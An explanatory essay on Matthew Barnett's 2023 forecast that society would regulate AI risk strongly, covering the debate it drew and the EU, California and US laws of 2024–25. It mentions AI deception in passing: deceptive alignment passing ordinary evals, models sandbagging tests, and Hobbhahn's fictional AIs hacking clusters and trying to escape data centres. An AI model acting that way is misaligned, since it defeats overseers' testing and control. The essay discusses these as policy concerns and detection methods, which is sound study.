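# Matthew Barnett's forecast of a strong societal response to AI risk

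## What Barnett predicted in 2023, and the view he argued against

Some AI researchers fear that future AI systems could escape human control and disempower or even kill humanity. A loose community of researchers, funders and campaigners has formed around that fear. Many of them are effective altruists, people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, or users of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. What this AI risk community should do depends partly on how it expects everyone else to respond. If governments and the public are going to ignore the danger, this small group must warn others or solve the problem itself, but it might be more useful doing something else if governments are going to act anyway.

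Matthew Barnett is a forecaster who writes about when powerful AI will arrive and how it will affect the economy. He has published with Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. On 1 November 2023, he posted *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* on LessWrong and the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site.

Barnett argued that the community had guessed wrong about how society would respond to AI risk. He expected broad safety regulation by default, meaning without further effort from the people and organisations already devoted to AI risk, and he wanted those people to worry about whether the rules would be good. Readers immediately raised objections, some of them serious.

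### The assumption of an inattentive humanity

Barnett called the opposing view the assumption of an inattentive humanity. It holds that society will not notice AI risk, or will do little about it, until it is too late. He thought most people who held this view never stated it but implied it in their stories about the future, in which humanity remains inattentive unless a few researchers carry out a "pivotal act", a drastic step that changes the whole strategic situation. He also found people who had stated the view outright.

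The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and wrote about the dangers of AI long before most academics did. In a 2017 essay, he argued that no event would ever serve as a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. A fire alarm, in his sense, creates common knowledge that it is time to act, so nobody has to fear looking foolish by acting first. Leading scientists had said they would be convinced AGI was close if they could see for themselves how to build it with current tools, if their own work no longer felt difficult, or if they met a machine whose intelligence still seemed magical to them. Yudkowsky objected that such signs would come far too late, because a machine that impressive might already be an AGI.

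Yudkowsky had made a related projection in 2013. People often told him that everyone would start to take the danger seriously as AI grew more sophisticated, but he expected little reaction. To outsiders, he thought, each breakthrough would look like one more press release, no different from Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess or Watson beating Ken Jennings on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Those who already talked about robot overlords would keep doing so. Fears about jobs would reinforce whatever people already believed about inequality or a basic income, and the same tiny group as before would care about making AI safe.

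Barnett traced this pessimism to a particular view of how AGI would arrive. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had described "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team finds a few deep insights, builds a program clever enough to rewrite itself, and sets off an intelligence explosion that takes "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Barnett agreed that nobody would regulate AI in such a world, because there would be little to see until the last moment. But he thought the scenario, at least taken literally, now looked very unlikely.

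Marius Hobbhahn's *The next decades might be wild* (2022) is a harder case for Barnett, because in it AI arrives gradually and visibly and society still fails to respond. It is a speculative story in which transformative AI comes around 2036. Someone uses an AI model to design a virus that kills about a thousand people. Another model tries to start a cult that will free it from its data centre. A medical AI hacks a large computing cluster and tries to recruit members of the public for an unspecified experiment. People who follow the news react as they did before the technology changed: they are concerned and then forget, as they forgot oil spills in the 2010s or the crypto scams of 2022.

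In Hobbhahn's scenario, politics prevents a strong response. In the years up to 2030, AI companies become as important to society as the big energy companies, can move their headquarters to whichever country offers the best terms, and lobby effectively. Politicians who want to regulate them risk driving away jobs and tax revenue. Officials deal with scams, hacking, discrimination, privacy and liability disputes, and never pass any foundational law. Long-term risk seldom reaches the agenda because voters have more pressing complaints about AI. Hobbhahn said he was not confident in any of this.

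The researcher Stefan Schubert did not find this plausible. He replied that people understand oil spills and don't expect one spill to lead to a wave of others. If an AI killed a thousand people, he expected the public to be far more frightened, because the technology would be new, poorly understood and getting substantially more powerful every year. He also thought that Hobbhahn overrated economic incentives and underrated governments' power over companies and their ability to aim a response at the right target. Schubert noted that how much the public worries and how much a government can do are fairly independent, and that Hobbhahn was pessimistic about both. The distinction matters because public fear does not lead to a law if the government is too weak to pass one.

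### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert had described the general error in 2016 and called it sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underrate how much people will do to avert a disaster they can see coming. His examples were Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution, forecasts of environmental ruin and exhausted resources, and the widespread expectation that the Y2K bug, a fault in how old software stored dates, would cripple computers on 1 January 2000. Schubert thought that most of these cases could have ended in catastrophe, but people prevented it with hard work and ingenuity.

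Part of his explanation was that extending a trend is easy, but working out how people will react to it is difficult. The other part was the difference between a warning, which gives the chance of disaster if nobody acts, and a prediction, which takes everything into account, including what people will do once they are frightened. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance if nobody acts and a 5% chance if people do, and there is a 90% chance that they will. The warning would be 40%, but the prediction would be 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5%, or 8.5%. Treating the warning as a prediction would overstate the danger almost fivefold.

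People may have a reason to blur the line between "disaster unless we act" and a flat prediction of disaster. The conditional warning is not very alarming, since everyone knows that some action will follow. A flat prediction alarms people into acting, which helps make the prediction false.

Schubert claimed only that the bias is one reason for less pessimism, which other reasons might outweigh. He agreed that societies do sleepwalk, especially when they cannot see the danger in time or cannot act once they have seen it. He guessed, without data, that people fail to distinguish such cases from others, so they sometimes expect too little sleepwalking but more often too much. Readers answered his examples with climate change, ruined fisheries and the Second World War, and one pointed out that a proper test would need a representative sample of old warnings. Without such a sample, the choice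 of examples largely determines the answer. Schubert added that people who study existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) have thought hard about these questions and may already have corrected for the bias, or overcorrected. Optimism can also be self-defeating if everyone relies on somebody else to act.

### The events of 2023

Barnett thought the year's news had strengthened Schubert's side of the argument. His first example was an executive order that President Joe Biden had signed on 30 October 2023, two days before he wrote. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law giving the president powers over industry, to make AI companies report to the government when they trained very large models and share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations, more than any model then known had taken to train, or 10^23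 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that writes technical standards, to draw up guidelines for red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out how it fails.

The order's definition of the models it covered bears directly on Barnett's argument. It named three kinds of serious risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful cyberattacks; and the evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The last of these had been the worry of a small community before it appeared in a federal document. But the order only required reports and gave nobody the power to stop a dangerous model. Any president could also revoke it, and Donald Trump did so in January 2025.

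The British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on the day Barnett posted. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* called it the week's second major government action on AI, and reported that 28 countries had signed the policy paper that Britain's technology minister released there. Barnett also pointed to a congressional hearing on AI risk, talk of imminent legislation, heavy press coverage of language models, and two public appeals. The first, an open letter in March, was a call for laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. More than 350 business leaders and researchers signed the second, a one-sentence statement from May that Durrani (2023) quoted in *Regulating AI will slow the pace of science*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their reasons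 may have varied, since one of them, the astronomer Martin Rees, later said that a takeover by a superintelligent machine was not his greatest worry.

Others in the community were surprised, as Barnett had hoped. He quoted Aaron Bergman, who guessed that somebody in 2018 would have given about a 1% chance to federal action at least this good. Peter Wildeford found that AI was advancing faster than expected and policy was doing much better than expected. Schubert concluded that if people had thought this response so improbable, their picture of society had been seriously wrong, and they should rethink more than one forecast.

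Barnett made two inferences from these events. First, he expected AI to draw much more attention as it grew dangerous, since it already drew this much in 2023, when it was still relatively harmless and its economic effects were tiny. Second, the reaction came soon after impressive new language models appeared, which suggested to him that the models had prompted it, rather than any special push by effective altruists.

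A sympathetic reader could fairly find the second inference weaker than the first. The timing suggests that nothing on this scale would have happened without the new models. It cannot show that campaigning contributed little, because the same models may have created an opportunity for campaigners. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement and the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, and both organisations belong to the community whose influence Barnett was discounting.

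### The prediction and the reasons for it

Barnett thought it most likely "by far" that society would adopt broad AI safety regulations as powerful systems came into wide use, as it had with many earlier technologies. He expected the rules to become stricter and wider in scope as the systems became more capable and ordinary people became more afraid of losing control of them. Governments would sympathise with many, though not all, of the community's concerns, and would "overwhelmingly" adopt reasonable-looking rules against the most obvious dangers, including an attempt by AI systems to seize power. Because Barnett was predicting how regulation would change over time, he could be right even if the modest rules of 2023 were quite inadequate.

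Barnett had held some version of this view before 2023. In December 2022, in *Updating my AI timelines*, he complained that people underrated his arguments for expecting regulation to delay AI, although he had cut his own estimate of the delay from 20 years to between 3 and 10. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a page of brief notes on the EA Forum, he argued instead from history that governments overregulate technologies often enough that one should expect a strong response to AI too.

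Barnett saw two ways in which heavy regulation might still fail to prevent a catastrophe. The first was that aligning AI, or getting it to pursue the aims its makers intend, might be so hard that no regulation short of an indefinite worldwide pause would be enough. He saw no strong evidence for that. The second was that regulators might write sloppy rules that missed the hardest parts of the problem. He had asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, which policies governments would never adopt, and Habryka had answered, "Any kind of eval system that's robust to deceptive alignment." An eval is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Deceptive alignment means that an AI system behaves as its developers wish during training and testing while pursuing other aims, so it would pass an ordinary eval.

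Habryka could be right if officials never came to worry about deception, or if they did but let shallow tests reassure them. Barnett doubted both, for the same three reasons he had expected regulation.

- People think ahead, and they frequently (he did not say always) rely on well-informed experts.
- AI capabilities will grow continuously and noticeably over years. That leaves time to get to know the risks of particular models, to demonstrate failures and to study them.
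- Not being killed by AI is a natural thing for people to care about, so nobody needs special training in effective altruism to want it.

Barnett's argument depends most on gradual progress. Experts need something to study before they can give useful advice, and the public will fear AI only after seeing it do something frightening. Barnett's answer to the possibility that deception might be extremely hard to detect also depends on gradual progress. In that case, he wrote, evidence would accumulate, for instance because researchers would build "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them, and regulators would tighten the rules as they learned. All of this takes time, so if the dangerous abilities arrived within a few months, people could respond too slowly even if they were as prudent as Barnett believed.

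### The deception forecast

To make his disagreement with Habryka precise, Barnett put a number on it. He gave a probability of 60–90% that the United States would adopt AI safety regulations before 2035 that include "sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models". He listed the sort of thing he had in mind:

- testing the model rigorously in a simulation, so that it can misbehave where no harm results;
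- getting the model "drunk", by altering its weights (the numbers that training has set inside it) and then questioning it under many different circumstances;
- asking a separate "lie detector" model to judge its answers;
- using mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to look for hidden motives;
- making many slightly different copies of it, in the hope that one is honest and exposes the rest.

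He did not claim that any of these methods was foolproof or say how many of them a law must require, and his forecast depends heavily on what counts as "sensible". He set up a question on the prediction market Manifold with more detailed conditions. Elsewhere in the post he said he expected regulation of roughly the quality you would get if mainstream safety researchers of the LessWrong sort were in charge of policy, which is a much higher standard than a clause about testing.

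A footnote raises the range to 75–94% if transformative AI arrives before 2035. In his post of December 2022 Barnett had used that term for AI that pushes the growth of the world economy above 30% a year, or for an event of comparable importance. The two ranges together imply a third figure, which he did not state: the chance of such regulation if transformative AI does *not* arrive by then. Take the midpoints, 75% overall and 84.5% with transformative AI, and assume purely for illustration that transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving in time. The overall figure has to be the weighted average of the two cases:

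0.75 = 0.5 × 0.845 + 0.5 × *p*

which gives *p* = 0.655, or 65.5%. With a 30% chance of transformative AI, *p* comes to about 71%. The lower chance may be nearer to Barnett's own view, since in December 2022 his median date for transformative AI was 2047. On either assumption he thought such rules more likely than not even if AI had failed to transform the economy by 2035. A slow decade for AI would therefore be only a partial excuse if the forecast failed.

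### What Barnett advised

Barnett argued that if regulation was coming anyway, the community should raise its bar for which problems deserve special attention and work only on those that others lack an incentive to solve. On policy, he favored "nuanced messaging" and cautious rules guided by experts over broad public advocacy. He singled out an earlier post that had recommended slowing AI down with "stupid regulations" as an example of the kind of strategy he distrusted. He preferred rules that start out modest and tighten as evidence comes in.

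A year earlier, in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, he had argued that opponents of AI who do not share the fear of human extinction will ask for rules that reduce that risk only by coincidence, and that bad rules may be difficult or impossible to remove later. He concluded that "better than nothing" is a poor reason to support a proposal, unless it is the only chance to regulate AI at all.

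Barnett's cautionary tale was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998, with strong support from both parties, to stop people from illegally copying music and films over the internet. The act made it an offence to get around the digital locks on copyrighted works, even when no copyright infringement followed. Some critics say this frightened cryptographers away from legitimate research and left computer systems less secure, with only a minor effect on piracy. Barnett admitted that the direct lessons for AI were unclear. But Congress had noticed a new technology, acted quickly, and got an important part of the law wrong. For AI, he most feared a similar failure, in which hasty rules reduce the risk slightly but do great harm to everything else.

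This fear is hard to reconcile with his forecast. If governments regulate deception about as well as safety researchers would, they seem unlikely to pass another law like the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Perhaps Barnett meant that governments would handle the most visible dangers well and others badly, though he did not say which dangers belonged in each group.

Barnett did name one problem that he expected to remain unsolved by default. When a reader asked for an example, he gave long-term value drift, in which the values of AI systems may change over time until they no longer resemble anything people would endorse (*All of Matthew Barnett's Comments + Replies*, Alignment Forum). He added the example to the post, along with a favourable mention of Dan Hendrycks, who has argued that evolutionary pressures will shape AI systems as they compete. Barnett suspected that the community neglected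 such questions because it expected even the easier problems to need heroic effort. He told the same reader that the truly hard parts of AI risk may be things that almost no one has thought about yet, since society will not deal on its own with a danger that is difficult to see.

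## Objections to the forecast and Barnett's replies

### Who deserves the credit for 2023

Most of the people who argued with Barnett agreed that governments had done more in 2023 than they had expected, but many disputed his explanation. In the LessWrong comments on *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, one reader wrote that the new policies had taken a huge amount of work, much of it by people in AI safety. This reader drew almost the opposite lesson from Barnett's, which was that trying to govern AI can succeed, so the community should do more of what had worked. Another reader thought most of the recent successes would not have happened without such work, and that the cause would need more people as lobbying against regulation grew.

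On the EA Forum, Ulrik Horn pointed to a ranking of think tanks on AI that put the Future of Life Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute above Chatham House, a much older foreign-policy institute. Siebe Rozendal doubted that the ranking meant much, since it came from a very broad survey and had several obscure institutes near the top. But Rozendal agreed with Horn about the community's influence. Rozendal thought the community had spent years making the arguments about AI risk respectable, so when famous researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton became worried, they could read up on the subject and speak openly.

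One LessWrong reader suggested, as a test, looking at places where the community had less influence. China had written rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes before the alarm of 2023. That year it added rules on generative AI that required companies to check their training data and red-team their models. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy think tank, traced the earlier rules to the Communist Party's long-standing worries about online content. Toutiao, a news app that chose stories by algorithm, threatened the party's control over what people read, and face-swap videos drew regulators' attention to deepfakes. The European Union had also drafted its AI Act before many people worried about extinction from AI.

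These cases are good evidence that governments will regulate AI without prompting from people who fear extinction. They are weaker evidence for the deception forecast, because the governments were mostly worried about other things. The reader who raised them thought that key parts of Biden's order showed the community's influence, and that without it the order would have looked more like the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House document about issues such as discrimination and privacy. Someone else quoted nonbinding Chinese white papers from 2018 and 2019 that mentioned threats to humanity and self-improving algorithms, so at least some people in China knew of the idea.

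Like the reader who had brought up China, Barnett concluded that there was plenty of support for regulation anyway and that the task was to make it effective. But if the part about losing control of AI comes from the community, it may not arise by default.

Barnett answered the credit objection more directly when a critic complained that his Manifold question was about what will happen rather than what would happen if the AI risk community did not intervene. He replied that predicting a world without intervention was "relatively valueless", because the community would almost certainly intervene.

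This is a sensible rule for setting up bets, since nobody can settle a bet about what would have happened otherwise. But Barnett's advice depends on a belief about what would happen without the AI risk community's efforts. He told the community to put less effort into problems that others would solve by default, and he thought strong regulation likely "regardless of what the AI risk community does". If the United States requires tests for deception in 2030 after years of campaigning, Barnett's forecast will have come true, but nobody will know whether the campaign was necessary.

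Barnett's partial defence is that he wrote about what would happen without *further* intervention. He can accept that earlier work mattered and still claim that the momentum will now last without more of it. This position is coherent, but the events of 2023 cannot establish it, because the community was still working hard.

### Whether talk becomes binding rules

One critic thought Barnett's forecast was premature. A LessWrong commenter found the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries had signed at the British summit, extremely vague, with barely a mention of control. Another passed on a report that the summit had hardly discussed agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), perhaps because the agents of 2023 were still mediocre. If that report was accurate, it counts against Barnett's premise that people think ahead. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) was much more positive in *Comment on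 the Bletchley Declaration*, and saw in the declaration an international consensus that frontier models could lead to catastrophic harm. Both descriptions may be right, since governments can agree about a danger while promising very little.

Harrison Durland asked on the EA Forum for a set of past cases in which politicians talked a great deal about a problem, with a count of how often real action followed. Nobody in the discussion had such a count. Durland agreed that people who had expected nothing useful from governments should change their minds somewhat, but said the action might still arrive late, weakened or aimed at lesser risks, after which governments would move on to the next crisis.

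A LessWrong commenter noted that tobacco, asbestos and health tonics laced with narcotics all sold for decades before regulation seriously restricted them. The commenter also argued that oil and drug companies still do much as they like because they have captured their regulators. Like Schubert's examples of averted disasters, these cases were picked to make a point, which weakens them as evidence. Tobacco and asbestos also partly fit Barnett's view, since governments eventually acted on both. But Barnett's forecast only runs to 2035, so a delay of decades in responding to AI would prove it wrong.

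Barnett replied that he had never called the policies of 2023 sufficient. His claim was about the trajectory of society's response, and he judged how well society was responding at a given time against the evidence and AI capabilities of that time. The critic had understood this, but found it less obvious that rules would keep getting stricter without the AI risk community, and thought the trend might even reverse.

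Under the trajectory reading, Barnett would also have to conclude that society has fallen behind if AI becomes far more capable while the rules stay the same, even if there are more rules than in 2023.

The two then could not settle on how to score their disagreement. The critic offered rough forecasts, all assuming that transformative AI had not yet arrived. One was about whether 10% of Americans would consider AI the most important issue in 2028, and another was about the future opinion of Evan Hubinger, a researcher known for his work on deceptive alignment. Barnett was more interested in the stringency, quality and scope of regulation, and pointed out that rules could be strict even if few voters ranked AI as their top issue. The critic doubted that anyone could define satisfying objective measures of policy.

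Barnett was right to distinguish public opinion from law, but doing so did not make his forecast more likely to be correct. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. At the time, federal policy was removing obstacles for the industry. Barnett's forecast would have done better on a test based on public support for rules than on the one he preferred.

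The critic had bet yes on Barnett's Manifold question but expected deceptive alignment to remain mostly unsolved in 2035. So someone can agree with the deception forecast and still think it is weak evidence about whether people will be safe.

### If alignment is very hard

Several readers thought the argument about society's attention was really about how hard it is to align AI. One LessWrong commenter found the recent government moves only slightly encouraging, and only because they made it a little more likely that governments would one day agree to halt AI development entirely. Little short of a halt would reassure this commenter, because nobody could explain how an AI system works and predict what it will do, as engineers on other dangerous projects usually can for theirs. Greg Colbourn complained on the EA Forum that people were accepting a risk of catastrophe from AGI at least a thousand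 times higher than they accept from nuclear power.

Barnett conceded much of this. He wrote that his disagreement with proposals to pause AI was often about the difficulty of alignment and had little to do with how society would respond. Two people could therefore expect governments to pass the same laws and still disagree about whether those laws would save lives.

Another LessWrong reader applied the objection to tests for deception. This reader thought good tests were unlikely because nobody had the tools to catch the most dangerous cases, and because people use "deception" for several different things that may each need a different test. The reader also thought legislators might pass a law that was inspired by the problem but did not solve it. Barnett's forecast allows for this, since it predicts only that the requirements will be "sensible".

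Barnett's fallback was that even if deception proved very hard to detect, evidence would accumulate and regulators would adapt. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that waiting for evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to gather. It also quotes people who treated missing evidence as a reason to hold back, among them Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, who saw no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. The same could happen with deception, because a company with no duty to look for it may never produce the findings that would persuade a regulator to require the search. Outside researchers can supply some of the evidence with model organisms, as Barnett expected, but his gradual process would work much better if some reporting rules came early.

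### The box in the basement

Barnett had called Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement" very unlikely, at least as literally portrayed, and LessWrong readers argued over whether that was fair. One reader expected takeoff, the period between AI that greatly speeds up research and AI far beyond human ability, to last months, thought weeks more likely than years, and counted this as a mild win for Yudkowsky. Another commenter defended Barnett, saying he had meant the whole picture, in which a few people with secret insights and consumer hardware outcompete the rest of the world. The actual AI laboratories, by contrast, were valued at around $100 billion. The first reader admitted missing the word "literally". Someone else in the discussion still gave about a 15% chance that hobbyists or a small team would build AGI, because much more efficient algorithms might remain undiscovered.

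A different reader thought that Barnett's defender had misunderstood the metaphor. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had explicitly separated how quickly a program with the right algorithms could become superhuman from who would build it. In this reader's view, Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about whether AGI needed one or two big insights or a great many small ones. Someone replied that Hanson had said a mind needs a great deal of *content*, meaning knowledge and routines, and had never claimed it needs a long list of algorithms. The commenter took this as an early emphasis on data and thought events had largely borne it out.

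Who won the 2011 debate matters little for the forecast. Large, highly visible companies may spend years building AI, and the last stage may still take only months. Another reader noted that there could be a lot of regulation and awareness before AI begins to improve itself without human help, and regulators could still fail to keep up afterwards. Barnett's point about the basement helps explain why society noticed AI in 2023, but it gives much less reason to think that society will respond fast enough in the last stage.

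### Warning shots

Barnett expected fear of AI to grow as people saw what it could do. Many in the community similarly hoped that a "warning shot", a harmful or alarming AI incident short of catastrophe, might prompt society to act. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that such an incident probably wouldn't change much. He pointed to the response to COVID. A pandemic that killed millions of people was about as strong a warning as possible against gain-of-function research, in which some laboratories make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, yet governments reformed this research only weakly. Soares expected reform to be even harder for AI because much stronger economic interests support it.

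The pandemic also supports Barnett's forecast. Governments that did little about virus research closed schools, borders and businesses within weeks to slow the virus. In 2020, the EA Forum commenter SammyDMartin argued that people underrate how strongly societies respond to a crisis, and suggested that this might apply to AI. Together, the responses to COVID suggest that governments work much harder to fight a harm already under way than to prevent the next one, and AI safety regulation is mostly prevention. However, the origin of COVID remains in dispute, so many people never saw it as a warning about laboratories. An AI incident with an obvious cause might have more effect.

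Holly Elmore, of the campaign group PauseAI US, argued that incidents move people only if someone has explained the danger beforehand. Otherwise, people will see only a strange accident. A comment on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* describes a similar approach to Congress, which is to prepare legislation and talk to people about it so that it is ready when members are willing to act. If Elmore is right, even a strong reaction to a future disaster would not show how people respond without such preparation.

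Barnett's supporters replied that at least one government was already acting without a warning shot. Britain had just set up an AI Safety Institute, which planned to test models for deception and for the ability to copy themselves. In the comments on *On the UK Summit*, one reader pointed out that nobody had yet seen a real case of deceptive alignment, and that anyone whose view of politics ruled out such tests needed to reconsider that view, "as Matthew Barnett said". SammyDMartin went further on the EA Forum, writing that the claim that officials would not worry about deception was now empirically false, and that the claim that superficial tests would reassure them was nearly so.

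The British plans are good evidence on the first point, but they were not yet much evidence on the second. In November 2023 the institute had not shown how thorough its tests would be, and it had no power to keep a model that failed them off the market.

SammyDMartin also thought the community was pessimistic because people who already found the importance of AI obvious in 2021 saw governments do nothing and concluded that governments were incapable. In SammyDMartin's view, officials had not yet understood the evidence. Another EA Forum reader blamed the libertarian leanings of the San Francisco Bay Area, where many in the community live. Barnett said that he broadly shared those leanings, but that they had led him to expect *more* regulation, because governments usually regulate frightening new technologies, though not always thoughtfully.

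### The stronger claim of 2024

Barnett took this thought much further on 25 April 2024. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, his brief notes on the EA Forum, he listed the views that made him more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and less willing to support heavy regulation. One was that the default social response would "likely be strong", given how often societies overregulate technologies. He found it difficult to name even one clearly underregulated technology. In his view, pushing for more AI regulation would therefore probably move it further past the best level.

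In 2023 Barnett expected regulation of roughly the quality that mainstream safety researchers would choose, though he warned that some of it might be badly designed. By 2024 he expected too much regulation, and instead of telling advocates that their help was mostly unnecessary, he told them it would probably do harm.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that synthetic biology and gain-of-function research were obvious examples of underregulated technologies. He thought AI was another, even leaving alignment aside. He gave about a 3% chance that someone would build an AI that year that could speed up AI research tenfold. He argued that if a foreign power stole such a system, it would damage American interests so badly that the government should already be requiring very high security. Barnett asked why Greenblatt thought the two biological fields needed more regulation.

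Greenblatt's two or three counterexamples do not refute Barnett's claim about most technologies, but Barnett had not counted cases either. Greenblatt's examples all involve a small chance of enormous harm. If AI poses the same kind of risk, how governments have treated consumer products or medicines may be a poor guide to how they will treat AI.

Whether regulation overshoots also depends on how much regulation is right, and Barnett's view of that depends heavily on his estimate of the danger. That same week, Tabarrok (2024) argued in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that government action on AI was likely to do harm. In the comments, Barnett described himself as "quite averse to very strong regulatory controls on AI". He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at not much more than 10%, and feared that burdensome rules would delay AI, so that people it might have saved would die. He also thought that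 unaligned AIs would probably have moral value of their own. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% could accept his prediction of what governments will do and still think they will do far too little.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had recently left OpenAI, asked whether Barnett would support a one-year pause. Barnett was open to it but unconvinced. As a crude measure of the harm from a year's delay, he used the share of the world's people who died each year before the pandemic, about 0.7%. If the chance of catastrophe were 10%, a pause would have to lower it by 0.7 percentage points, or about 7% of the risk, to be worthwhile. Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause right around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points and give about half the benefit of a ten-year pause.

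### Whether advocacy adds anything

Kokotajlo's guess points to a gap in Barnett's original argument. Even if regulation is very likely, advocating for it may still do a lot of good, because a law's date and strictness matter as well as its chance of passing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would cut the risk of catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.5%, and that it has a 90% chance of passing without a campaign. A campaign that raised this chance to 92% would reduce the risk over the next ten years by about 0.02 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.1 percentage points. One that left the chance at 90% but brought the law forward by two years would reduce it by about 0.9 × 2 × 0.5, or 0.9 points.

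Barnett's 2024 claim that campaigners could push regulation past the right level assumes that advocacy affects how strict regulation is. From then on, his case against them depended on the direction of their influence and no longer on whether they had any.

Some people in the community shared part of his worry. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* warned that regulation can do net harm if it isn't explicitly aimed at existential risk, though its author later changed their mind. Kokotajlo said that even if he had a megaphone to the whole world, he would not use it to call for more AI regulation in general. He wanted specific rules, starting with one requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do. Barnett told a LessWrong critic that he mainly opposed public campaigning and supported people who tried to make policy well targeted. The critic replied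 that most people in AI governance already seemed to be trying to do that.

*Best practices already exist* argues that the shortage is of political will rather than good proposals, since companies and governments have yet to adopt even cheap precautions that experts have already worked out. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, was puzzled by writers he admired, who agreed that AI could soon cause disasters and that targeted rules against catastrophe were needed, but opposed an actual bill of that kind. Barnett's preference for careful, expert-guided rules carries the same danger, since there is always a better bill to wait for. Waiting makes sense only if Barnett is right that regulation will come anyway.

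Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to speed up the automation of work. In EA Forum comments from this period, he argued against pausing AI and acknowledged that he stood to profit from his position, but said he had formed his main views before he had any plan to start a company. His notes of April 2024, written about a year before Mechanize launched, support this. He still thought there was a small but credible risk of human extinction, and put his median date for transformative AI at around 2045. He did not repeat or withdraw his forecast about regulation in these comments.

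One of Barnett's new arguments is in some tension with his 2023 forecast. He compared pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, and predicted that the case for a pause would become less credible as AI accounted for more of the economy's growth. He was arguing about what people *should* do. But if voters and politicians come to weigh the costs of a pause as he does, strict rules will become harder to pass as AI becomes more capable, whereas he had forecast that they would become easier to pass.

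## Laws and reversals in 2024 and 2025

In the two years after Barnett's post, the European Union, California and New York adopted binding rules for the most powerful AI models. But the US federal government withdrew the rules it had and then tried to stop the states from making their own.

### Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Much of it deals with particular uses of AI, such as hiring or credit scoring, but in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, legislators added duties for companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's order. The developer must evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce any large-scale risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in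 August 2025. The Act lets the European Commission fine companies from August 2026, up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four risks, including losing control of a model. They must also run evaluations in ways that make it harder for a model to deceive the testers, for instance by deliberately doing badly.

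The EU's AI Act and its code of practice fit Barnett's general prediction better than anything else from these two years. The Act is binding, the fines are large, and the code deals directly with loss of control. It is less clear that this response happened by default, because Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn about extinction, helped lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter. The EU has also moved to loosen some of its plans. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, though it did not propose changing the dates for general-purpose models.

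### The veto of SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether their models could cause critical harm, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener). They would also have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch their models off, according to *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

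The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, an account drawn largely from anonymous supporters of the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about where AI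 was heading.

Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 concern the form of regulation, and his preference for adaptable, evidence-based rules is close to Barnett's own, but these objections may not fully explain the veto. His first objection was that the bill applied only to models trained with enormous computing power, yet the law he signed a year later also applies only to such models. Newsom begins his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and in Hobbhahn's scenario politicians hold back for fear of losing such companies. Astral Codex Ten blames wealthy investors with ties to Newsom, though its account deserves some caution because it was on the losing side.

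The veto counts against Barnett's forecast, whatever the governor's motives. Barnett had predicted that governments would "overwhelmingly" adopt reasonable-looking rules against the most obvious dangers. The public and both chambers wanted such rules, but the governor blocked them alone.

### The federal reversal and the Paris summit

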